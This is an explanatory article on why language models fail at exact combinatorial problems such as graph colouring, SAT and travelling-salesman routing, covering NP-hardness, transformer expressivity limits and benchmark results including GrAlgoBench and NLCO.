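# Why large language models are unreliable solvers of exact combinatorial problems

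## What an exact combinatorial problem asks for, and how a language model answers it

Solving a combinatorial problem means finding the best of a finite but usually enormous number of arrangements, such as the order in which a van should visit its customers or the time slot for each exam in a school. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give good answers to small problems. They are much less reliable when the answer has to be exact, and they fail more often as the problem grows.

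Researchers have several explanations for this. The problems may be too hard for any quick method, or the model may misinterpret the problem in the prompt. Small errors may accumulate over a long calculation. The model may also reproduce a familiar pattern instead of computing the answer, or fail to detect that its answer is wrong. Telling these explanations apart takes a little graph theory and complexity theory, and some idea of how conventional programs solve the same problems exactly.

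### Graphs, colourings and tours

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between pairs of them, called edges. Two vertices that share an edge are neighbours. A graph with six vertices, numbered 0 to 5, can illustrate most of what follows. Vertex 0 shares an edge with each of the other five, and four more edges (4-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 3-5) connect those five in a path. A concrete case like this one is called an *instance* of a problem.

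A k-colouring of a graph gives every vertex one of k colours so that neighbours always differ. For example, if the vertices are exams, and an edge between two exams means that some student sits both, then the colours are time slots and a colouring is a timetable without clashes.

Three colours are enough for the six-vertex graph. Vertex 0 is a neighbour of every other vertex, so it needs a colour to itself, and the other two colours must alternate along the path 4-1-2-3-5. One valid colouring makes vertex 0 red, vertices 4, 2 and 5 green, and vertices 1 and 3 blue. Vertex 0 can take any of three colours, and the other two can then alternate in two ways, so 6 of the 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign three colours to six vertices are valid.

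Adding a tenth edge, 4-5, closes the path into a ring of five vertices around vertex 0. Two colours cannot alternate around a ring with an odd number of vertices, so the ring needs three colours and vertex 0 needs a fourth. The number of valid three-colourings therefore falls from six to zero.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. Vertices 0, 1 and 2 form a clique of three, which proves that two colours are too few. But a graph can need more colours than its largest clique has vertices. The graph with the extra edge 4-5 has no clique of four, yet it needs four colours.

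The travelling-salesman problem is the other standard example. Given the distance between every pair of cities, the task is to find the shortest tour, a route that visits each city once and returns to its start. Even with twenty cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours.

A *feasible solution* is an answer that satisfies every constraint, whether or not it is the best one. For example, an exam timetable that wastes a slot is feasible if no student has two exams at once. An *exact solution* is a provably best feasible solution, or a correct statement that no feasible solution exists.

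### Yes/no problems, optimisation problems and NP-hardness

"Can three colours do it?" is a yes/no problem, or decision problem. "What is the smallest number of colours?" is an optimisation problem. We can solve the optimisation problem by asking the yes/no question for one colour, then two, then three, and stopping at the first "yes". An exact answer of three is therefore correct only if a colouring with three colours exists and no colouring with two colours does.

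Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by how the number of computing steps grows with the length n of the input. Stephen Cook sets out the standard definitions in *The Millennium Prize Problems*, edited by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles. The class P contains the problems for which some algorithm answers every instance within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. Colouring with two colours is in P. Once one vertex is coloured, the colours of its neighbours are forced, then those of their neighbours, until the whole connected piece is coloured or two neighbours have the same colour. By contrast, trying every assignment of three colours takes 3ⁿ attempts for n vertices, which is 729 for six vertices and about 4 × 10²⁸ for sixty. Cook concedes that a polynomial algorithm is not always practical, since one that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is hopeless even for n = 10. But for problems that arise naturally,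 being in P and being solvable in practice usually go together.

The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. For each "yes" instance there is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a simple program confirm the answer. For three-colouring the certificate is a valid colouring, and the checking program only has to compare the two ends of every edge. In symbols, a problem L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test R such that

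x ∈ L ⇔ there is a y, of length polynomial in that of x, for which R(x, y) holds.

The definition asks for nothing of the kind when the answer is "no", and a "no" is often much harder to check.

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of true/false variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "a or b or not c". The six-vertex colouring problem turns into SAT with 18 variables, one for each statement of the form "vertex 4 is green". Six clauses require every vertex to have some colour. Another 27, one for each edge and colour, forbid the two ends of an edge to share that colour. All 33 clauses can be satisfied together exactly when the graph has a three-colouring. A translation that always preserves the answer and can be carried out by a program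 in polynomial time is called a polynomial-time reduction. Because colouring has such a reduction to SAT, any fast method for SAT would also give a fast method for colouring.

A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. Cook showed in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin independently reached a similar result. *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (Karp, 1972) extended this to many classic problems in areas such as routing, packing and assignment. Either all of these problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. Three-colouring is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a graph has a clique containing half of its vertices. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, whether or not it is in NP itself. The optimisation problems of finding the smallest number of colours and finding the shortest tour are NP-hard.

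The P versus NP question is whether fast algorithms exist for these problems. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that it was still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs about a related mathematical problem that week. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. This limit concerns how the work grows across an infinite family of instances, so it does not make any particular graph with six vertices hard.

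An *exact algorithm* for an NP-hard problem guarantees the best answer but is slow in the worst case. An *approximation algorithm* runs in polynomial time but guarantees only an answer within a stated factor of the best. How close it can come depends heavily on the problem. For the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, a fast algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of the optimum. For the minimum number of colours needed to colour a graph, even a very loose approximation is NP-hard.

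A *heuristic* is a rule that tends to work but doesn't guarantee how close its answer is to the best one. Greedy colouring, for example, takes the vertices in some order and gives each the first colour that none of its neighbours has yet. On the six-vertex graph, it uses three colours with the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 but four with the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 0. The four-colour answer is feasible, so checking only for clashes would not reveal that it uses more colours than necessary.

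### How exact search works

The basic exact method is backtracking. It colours one vertex at a time, and when a vertex has no colour left it returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. The run below, on the six-vertex graph, takes the vertices in the order 0, 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 and tries red, then green, then blue for each.

| Step | Vertex | Neighbours that have a colour | Result |
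|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | red |
| 2 | 4 | 0 red | green |
| 3 | 3 | 0 red | green |
| 4 | 1 | 0 red, 4 green | blue |
| 5 | 2 | 0 red, 1 blue, 3 green | no colour left |
| 6 | 1 | 0 red, 4 green | no alternative to blue; go back further |
| 7 | 3 | 0 red | blue, since green led to a dead end |
| 8 | 1 | 0 red, 4 green | blue |
| 9 | 2 | 0 red, 1 blue, 3 blue | green |
| 10 | 5 | 0 red, 3 blue | green |

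The mistake was colouring vertex 3 green at step 3. Green was legal then, and the mistake became apparent only two steps later. To recover, the program needs an accurate record of the choices it has made and the alternatives it has already tried.

Backtracking is exact because it rejects a colour only when that colour clashes with a neighbour or when every way of continuing has failed. It still saves a great deal of work. Once vertex 0 is red, ruling out red for vertex 4 eliminates 81 of the 729 complete assignments in one comparison. On the graph with the extra edge 4-5, the same procedure runs out of options after 12 dead ends, which proves that no three-colouring exists.

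Branch and bound adapts this idea to optimisation. The program stores the best complete solution so far, and for each partial solution it computes a bound, a value that no completion can beat. Suppose that the best tour so far is 500 km long, and that a partial route has covered 380 km with five cities still to visit. The van must still leave its current city and each of those five, so the rest of the trip is at least as long as the sum of the shortest roads out of each of these six cities. If that sum is 130 km, every completion is at least 510 km long, and the program can skip the whole branch. This never discards a better tour, because the estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. In colouring, cliques can provide the bound. Once the search has found a three-colouring of the six-vertex graph, it can stop, because vertices 0, 1 and 2 form a clique and therefore need three colours.

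Clause-learning solvers work on the SAT version of a problem and prune the search by recording the reasons for failure. After each choice, the solver finds clauses with only one possibility left and fills that possibility in. On the original six-vertex graph, it only has to choose red for vertex 0 and green for vertex 4, and all the other colours follow. With the edge 4-5 present, those two choices leave vertex 5 without a colour. Ordinary backtracking would undo the last choice and carry on, and it can then hit the same conflict repeatedly, as *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) illustrates on a small formula. A clause-learning solver traces the conflict back through its deductions and adds a new clause that captures the cause, in this case "if vertex 4 is green, then vertex 1, 2, 3 or 5 is red". None of those four can be red while vertex 0 is red, so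 the clause immediately rules out green for vertex 4, and it stays available for the rest of the search. The search remains exact because every learnt clause follows logically from clauses the solver already has, so adding it can never remove a solution (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008, *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*).

All of these methods can be impractically slow in the worst case. A SAT solver may not answer within a reasonable time, as Fichte and colleagues point out, though solvers do far better on many practical problems than worst-case theory suggests. If an exact method does return an answer, that answer is correct, provided the program has no bugs.

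### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on quite different lines. It is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. A simple program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. The answer grows in this way, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, …, yₘ, the probability of the whole answer is the product

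p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Nothing in this loop is specific to colouring. Suppose a prompt lists the nine edges and asks for a three-colouring, and the model replies straight away with six colours. The network then has to choose each colour while producing a token or two. No separate step compares the colours at the two ends of an edge, or changes a colour once it is in the text. The network may well have learnt in training to favour colours that fit the edges in the prompt, but a valid answer depends on those learnt tendencies because the loop does not enforce validity. For comparison, six random colours would be valid 6 times in 729. If the other five vertices avoided the colour of vertex 0 but were otherwise coloured at random, the answer would be valid one time in sixteen.

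A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. It helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can serve as scratch paper, and a longer text allows more steps in sequence. A model can write "vertex 2 has no colour left, so go back to vertex 3" and then continue from there, much as the backtracking program did at steps 5 to 7. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model for attempts that reach a good final answer.

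Even so, a chain of thought that looks like backtracking is still a series of predicted tokens. The backtracking program reads the same edge list from memory every time, while the model has to retrieve the right edges from the prompt at every step and recall from its own earlier text which colours it has tried. If it writes that vertex 3 has no alternative left when blue is still open, nothing outside the text prevents the error. A search that needs millions of steps would also take millions of lines to write out in full, and models can write only a limited amount.

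### Text-only solving, code-based solving and solver delegation

A language model does not have to do the search itself, and much of the disagreement about what these models can do comes from confusing cases where the model does the search with cases where something else does it.

In *text-only solving*, the model works out the answer in text, with or without a chain of thought, and runs no code. Reading the graph, choosing the colours, tracking the search and checking the result all depend on token prediction.

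In *code-based solving* the model writes a program and a computer runs it. For the six-vertex graph, a dozen lines of code could loop through all 729 assignments and print those in which no edge has two ends of the same colour. The computer will run the loop reliably, but the program may contain a bug, leave out an edge, or use the greedy rule and present the result as the minimum. A correct program may still be far too slow, as this loop would be for sixty vertices.

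*Solver delegation* narrows the language model's task further. The model translates the problem into a formal encoding, such as the 33 clauses above, and passes it to a *classical solver*, a conventional program for exact search. This might be a SAT solver, an integer programming solver or a general constraint solver. The language model no longer designs the search, but it still has to state the problem correctly. If it omits the edge 4-5 from the ten-edge graph, the solver will quickly solve the wrong problem and return a valid three-colouring of the nine-edge graph.

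A result for one of these arrangements is therefore weak evidence about the others. A model that fails at colouring graphs in text may still write a correct colouring program, because writing the program takes no more steps for a graph with sixty vertices than for one with six. A high score with a solver shows that the model translates problems well, but does not show whether it could have found any colouring unaided. Some chat products run code when answering ordinary questions, so a report that a model "solved" a set of scheduling problems means little unless it is clear which tools the model had.

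## How much of the unreliability NP-hardness explains

If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly. This limit applies to language models because a language model running on a computer is an algorithm. It is the most general explanation for why language models fail at such problems, and part of it follows from theorems. How much it explains depends on what a model can compute in one step and over many steps, and on whether the failures occur on the instances that are hard in theory.

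### From complexity theory to a limit on transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This makes training fast, but it also means that the number of sequential steps the network can perform to choose a single token does not grow with the length of the prompt.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). The theorem uses the class TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The theorem assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that every number inside the network has O(log n) bits when the input has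 n tokens. Everything such a transformer can compute in one pass lies in logspace-uniform TC⁰, where "logspace-uniform" means that a program with very little memory can construct the circuit for each input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical system uses, so coarse rounding does not cause this limit.

TC⁰ lies inside P and probably covers only a small part of it. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related theorem by Peng and colleagues about 2-SAT, which is satisfiability with two literals per clause. A transformer that answers in one pass cannot solve 2-SAT in general unless L = NL, an equality about computing with very little memory that most theorists doubt. Since 2-SAT is in P, the one-pass limit also affects some easy problems and has no special connection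 with NP-hardness.

A chain of thought relaxes the limit because each new token adds another pass through the network. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve all the problems in P and no others. The proof again assumes log precision. It also assumes simplified attention, which averages over the highest-scoring positions in the text, and a slightly generalised rescaling step between layers.

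The upper limit holds because an ordinary computer can work out each token in polynomial time, and so can work out polynomially many tokens in polynomial time. The proof of the other direction constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape and a moving head. In the construction outlined in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the generated tokens record the machine's state and what it writes on the tape, and the transformer adds up the head's past movements to find its current position. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer could simulate any Turing machine, including one that runs a complete backtracking search. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

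The whole argument then has three lines:

1. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly.
2. A transformer that writes at most a polynomial number of tokens is a polynomial-time algorithm.
3. So if P ≠ NP, no such transformer solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly.

Language models usually sample their tokens randomly, so the strict version also has to rule out randomised polynomial-time algorithms. Most theorists believe that randomness doesn't let polynomial-time algorithms solve any more problems.

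### The status of P versus NP

The first line depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, by people or machines.

AI systems have already proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which complexity theorists had treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no polynomial-size circuit that adds and multiplies numbers can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. They do not settle P versus NP.

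The case for P ≠ NP remains informal. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT without success, and finding one would put every problem in NP into P at once. Gasarch calls the second reason more compelling. The first now looks weaker, because a long failure to find better algorithms also supported three other hardness conjectures, and AI systems refuted all three in October 2026. But the improvements were small. One conjecture concerned 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given integers add up to zero, and its running time fell from n² to n^1.9992.

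### What a worst-case limit leaves open

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a model that is right about every instance of every size, but it is compatible with a model that fails on one graph in a billion. Fortnow similarly argues that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Real models also have a maximum prompt length, so each can face only finitely many instances, and a program could in principle store all the answers in a table.

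NP-hardness limits classical solvers too, yet they still handle many large practical problems. It cannot explain why a language model gets a particular graph colouring wrong when a solver colours the same graph in a fraction of a second.

When an instance is too hard, an exact solver runs out of time and returns nothing, while a language model often gives an answer anyway, such as a colouring with clashes or a false claim that no colouring exists. NP-hardness implies that a polynomial-time method that always answers must sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't explain why a model answers confidently when it could have written that its search was incomplete.

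Language models make errors even on graphs with eight vertices, where a short program can try all 3⁸ = 6,561 three-colourings almost instantly. NP-hardness cannot explain these errors, because it concerns how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### How far a token budget stretches

Growth rates matter once a search has to fit into text. The better exact algorithms for three-colouring avoid trying every colouring and are guaranteed to take no more than about 1.33ⁿ steps for n vertices. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of about 1.1996ⁿ for finding the largest clique. The best algorithms for the travelling-salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring polynomial factors, these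 bounds give the following numbers of steps.

| Vertices or cities | Three-colouring | Largest clique | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 5,200 | 240 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 60 | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 55,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues limited each response to 32,768 tokens. At a terse 20 tokens per search step, that limit allows about 1,600 steps. The bound for three-colouring reaches 1,600 steps at 26 vertices. At 100 vertices, the search would take about 50 trillion tokens.

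Ten times as many tokens allow only about eight more vertices. For example, an internal Claude model used 14 million output tokens to find the new algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). With that budget and 20 tokens a step, the same bound for three-colouring would reach about 47 vertices.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT (three literals per clause) with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms whose exponent is of order n · log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. The improvement also applies to three-colouring, which can be encoded as 3-SAT with only three variables per vertex. It does not extend to the travelling-salesman problem,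 because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

In practice, the numbers in the table still hold. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that an improved version of Anthropic's method overtakes the best older algorithms for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The theory has not changed much either. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms have not refuted, would if true still rule out any algorithm for three-colouring that runs in 2^(n^0.99) steps.

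All these figures are guarantees for the worst graph of each size, and many graphs need far less search. So a token budget explains a failure only if the instance needs a long search. To test this explanation, researchers need instances whose difficulty they can control separately from their size.

### Random formulas near the threshold

Random 3-SAT offers that control. A generator draws m random clauses over n variables, and the ratio m/n largely determines how hard the formula is. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with few clauses has many satisfying assignments, and adding clauses reduces their number until almost certainly none remain. Formulas go from nearly always satisfiable to nearly never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and this change becomes sharper as n grows.

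Search takes longest near this threshold. Well below it, solutions are so common that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, there are so many clauses per variable that each wrong choice leads to a contradiction within a few steps. Around 4.27, there are few solutions or none, but the clauses are still few enough that a wrong choice can take many steps to produce a contradiction. This happened on a small scale in the six-vertex graph, where backtracking coloured vertex 3 green and hit the dead end two steps later.

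Hazra and colleagues tested language models across the threshold in April 2025. They generated about 5,000 formulas, including 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. In the main version, they presented each formula as a puzzle about ordering food for a group with likes and dislikes. The model had to choose dishes that satisfied everyone or report that no such choice existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well in the two easy regions and fell to about 10% in the hard one. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the comparison, did better in the hard region than the others in the easy regions.

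Guessing would also produce this pattern, which looks like the one the hardness explanation predicts. Any plausible assignment is likely to work when a formula has few clauses, and "no solution" is usually correct when it has many, but neither guess is reliable in between. Except for R1, the models' accuracy followed the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula, as expected from guessing. R1's accuracy stayed steady regardless of that proportion, which is consistent with some kind of search. A formula with ten variables also has only 1,024 possible assignments, so even the hardest one is tiny by the standards of complexity theory.

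In a later experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*) tested 12 models, the newest of them GPT-5, on larger formulas. Each formula had 75 variables, and there were 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. They also asked each model how many branching decisions it had made. The solver MiniSat needed the most decisions near the threshold, but the models' reported counts did not peak there. These counts are weak evidence about what the models did, because a model can write down any number. A clearer problem was that the models tended to call every formula satisfiable.

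Zhang, Chen and Chen therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. On 2-SAT, several reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o1, scored very highly even with more than 50 variables. On 3-SAT, all the models had very limited ability beyond about 25 variables. Since the two tasks look almost the same, this contrast is the best evidence here that the amount of search matters for capable models. Some of the gap may still come from 3-SAT's longer prompts, since the threshold for 2-SAT is one clause per variable, about a quarter of the threshold for 3-SAT.

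### Failures on problems with fast algorithms

If NP-hardness were the main cause of failure, models should be reliable on problems in P. The GrAlgoBench benchmark (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, February 2026) allows a direct check, because only one of its nine tasks is NP-hard. It groups the tasks by the kind of reasoning models tend to use on them: listing candidates ("enumeration"), following paths through the graph ("exploration") or making a series of locally best choices ("intuition").

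The researchers extracted 2,700 graphs of 8 to 160 vertices from real networks, such as Wikipedia links and city streets, with 50 graphs for each task at each of six sizes. They collected eight text-only responses per problem from most models and four from the most expensive ones. A problem counts as solved by majority vote if the most common answer is correct. The last column gives the majority-vote accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, on graphs with 121 to 160 vertices.

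| Kind of reasoning | Tasks, from easy to hard | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Highest number of neighbours; heaviest triangle; largest clique | Clique is NP-hard, the others are in P | 63% |
| Exploration | Counting heavy paths in a tree; counting vertices within k steps; longest shortest path | All in P | 37% |
| Intuition | Largest subgraph in which every vertex has at least k neighbours; minimum spanning tree; vertex with the fewest others within a given distance | All in P | 8% |

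The task categories ranked in the same order of accuracy for almost every model at every size. The only NP-hard task is therefore in the category where models are most accurate, and the kind of reasoning a task requires predicts accuracy better than its complexity class does.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect all the vertices of a graph with the least total edge weight. A simple method solves it exactly by going through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeping each one unless it closes a loop. The largest graphs in the benchmark have about 408 edges on average, so the method takes a few hundred decisions, which should fit into 32,768 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B all scored zero on graphs of that size. When the same models could write and run code, they scored between 84% and 100% by majority vote.

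The ranking needs some care because the enumeration score averages the clique task with two easier ones. The graphs are also sparse, so the largest clique in each is probably small, and a model can guess its size. The spanning tree task requires the total weight of more than a hundred edges, and one mistake usually makes the total wrong. GrAlgoBench therefore gives little evidence that models are good at NP-hard problems, but it does show that they can fail badly at problems in P.

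Another of its experiments lengthened the prompt without changing the problem. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues gave the vertices of graphs with 80 vertices and 200 edges longer and longer names, so the input grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On the heaviest-triangle task, DeepSeek R1 fell from 100% to 22%, and GPT-oss-120B from 68% to 10%. Longer names don't make a graph harder to search, so complexity theory cannot explain this decline.

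The researchers also had another language model classify the errors in wrong responses, and three postgraduate students checked a sample. In its wrong responses, Qwen3-32B usually had a workable method but applied it wrongly. Choosing an unsuitable algorithm accounted for under 6% of its errors on the exploration and intuition tasks, while mistakes in carrying out a suitable algorithm accounted for 35% and 49%. Misremembering the graph accounted for more than 21% in each category.

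### Why near-optimal answers can be hard too

Asking for a good answer instead of the best one avoids NP-hardness for the knapsack problem, but for many other problems, approximating the best answer more closely than a fixed limit is also NP-hard.

Max Cut, a standard example, is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In the six-vertex graph, the best division puts vertices 4, 2 and 5 on one side and cuts seven of the nine edges. No division can cut more, because the triangles 0-1-4 and 0-2-3 share no edge and every division leaves at least one edge of each triangle uncut. For large graphs, a technique called semidefinite programming replaces the choice of group for each vertex with a smooth geometric problem, solves that in polynomial time and rounds the result back to two groups. It guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum.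 For decades, nobody could improve on this guarantee or prove that doing so was NP-hard.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, supplied the missing explanation. In a unique game, every vertex of a graph receives one of k labels, and each edge has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. The simplest case is two-colouring, where red at one end of an edge requires green at the other. If some labelling satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find, because one vertex's label determines the labels of all the vertices connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard once a few rules may fail. He conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1% can.

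OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. Its main consequence, Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, is that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a large family of optimisation problems. Max Cut belongs to this family, so exceeding 87.8% of the optimum by any fixed margin is NP-hard. OpenAI also released proofs that do not rely on unique games, both for Max Cut and for constraint satisfaction problems in general.

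Graph colouring is even harder to approximate. In September 2026, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT released a proof of a related conjecture about "4-to-1" games (Huxiu, 2026, *7年心血恐被AI抢先*). The result implies that colouring a three-colourable graph with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that could always colour such graphs with a hundred colours would therefore prove that P = NP.

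Like the limit on exact answers, these are worst-case results that apply to every polynomial-time method. They explain why, if P ≠ NP, no language model with a polynomial token budget can guarantee near-optimal answers to Max Cut or colouring problems. A model, or the greedy rule, may still colour an ordinary exam timetable well.

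## Error rates in text-only solving, and how they grow with problem size

Worst-case theorems do not establish how often a model gets an ordinary timetable or delivery route wrong. Researchers measure this by testing models on many instances with known best answers. The measured error rate depends heavily on what they count as an error.

### Feasibility, optimality and the gap

The *feasibility rate* is the share of instances for which a model gives a feasible solution. The *exact-optimality rate* is the share for which it gives a feasible solution as good as the best one. The *optimality gap* measures how much worse than the best a feasible solution is. If the model's answer costs f and the best answer costs f*, then

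gap = (f − f*) / |f*|,

with the numerator reversed when the aim is to make something as large as possible. The greedy rule's four-colour answer for the six-vertex graph, for example, has a gap of (4 − 3)/3, or 33%. An infeasible answer has no gap, so researchers average the gap over feasible answers only. A model that fails outright on the hardest instances can therefore have a smaller average gap than one that solves them badly.

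A model can score high on feasibility and low on optimality. In the travelling-salesman problem, any list that contains each city once is a feasible tour, so a model could produce one without using the distances. An optimal tour must also be at least as short as every other feasible tour, which depends on the distances.

*Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which DeepSeek-V3.2 plans grocery deliveries to nine houses. Each van holds 100 units and the orders add up to 121, so the job needs at least two vans. The model groups the houses by location and tries three sequences of stops for the longer route, with lengths of 314.94, 313.79 and 275.27. It also works out that three vans would be worse, then stops with a total distance of 436.96.

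The plan is feasible, but swapping the first two stops on the longer route would save another 11 units, so the gap is at least 2.6%. The model had compared only a few plans. It also had no lower bound of the kind branch and bound uses, so it could not tell whether a better plan existed.

### NLCO: 43 problems without code or solvers

The grocery problem comes from NLCO, a benchmark for text-only solving that Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026. It covers 43 problems in areas such as routing, scheduling, packing and facility location. Each problem has 50 instances at each of three sizes, for a total of 6,450. The researchers took most of the data from standard libraries, for example by sampling 20 points from a map of 200, and used a language model to rewrite each instance as an everyday story.

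Classical solvers supplied the reference answers, and even the largest instances are small by their standards.

| Problem | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman (cities) | 5–10 | 11–15 | 16–25 |
| Graph colouring, largest clique (vertices) | 8–12 | 13–18 | 19–25 |
| Knapsack, bin packing (items) | 5–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 |
| Job-shop scheduling (jobs) | 2–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
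| Job-shop scheduling (machines) | 2–3 | 3–5 | 5–6 |

Every instance has a feasible solution, so NLCO does not test whether a model can recognise an impossible problem. It also gives full credit for an optimal answer that the model has not proved optimal.

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025, three of them both with and without reasoning mode, for a total of 16 configurations. The table gives percentages for small, medium and large instances, then the average number of output tokens on large instances.

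| Model | Feasible | Optimal | Tokens, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.4 | 91.6 / 76.8 / 60.9 | 27,700 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 / 98.0 / 95.5 | 90.9 / 72.8 / 57.2 | 16,646 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 / 96.7 / 93.2 | 89.0 / 70.4 / 53.0 | 20,590 |
| o4-mini | 98.9 / 96.5 / 92.5 | 89.3 / 70.7 / 53.1 | 23,426 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7 / 96.8 / 92.9 | 88.2 / 69.1 / 54.1 | 19,403 |
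| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard | 93.4 / 86.1 / 78.5 | 72.1 / 47.7 / 31.1 | 4,019 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 90.7 / 79.1 / 69.4 | 69.9 / 42.4 / 25.5 | 12,351 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 70.4 / 58.1 / 48.9 | 38.7 / 17.5 / 7.8 | 3,328 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, missed the best answer on about one in twelve small instances and almost two in five large ones. Its answers were almost always feasible, even on large instances. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern, and about nine in ten of its wrong answers on large instances were feasible. Checking only whether these models' answers obeyed the rules would therefore miss most of their errors. The smaller Qwen3-14B, in standard mode, broke the rules in more than half of its answers on large instances.

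### Which problems go wrong

The overall scores average over problems of very different difficulty. The next table gives the average score across all 16 configurations for nine of the 43 problems, again as percentages for small, medium and large instances. Weak models pull these averages down, so the table is more useful for comparing problems than for judging the best models.

| Problem | Feasible | Optimal |
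|---|---|---|
| Largest clique | 93 / 89 / 85 | 90 / 83 / 78 |
| Largest independent set | 88 / 86 / 79 | 83 / 73 / 63 |
| Graph colouring | 81 / 71 / 61 | 76 / 67 / 55 |
| p-centre | 96 / 95 / 88 | 92 / 73 / 54 |
| p-median | 97 / 95 / 87 | 90 / 70 / 44 |
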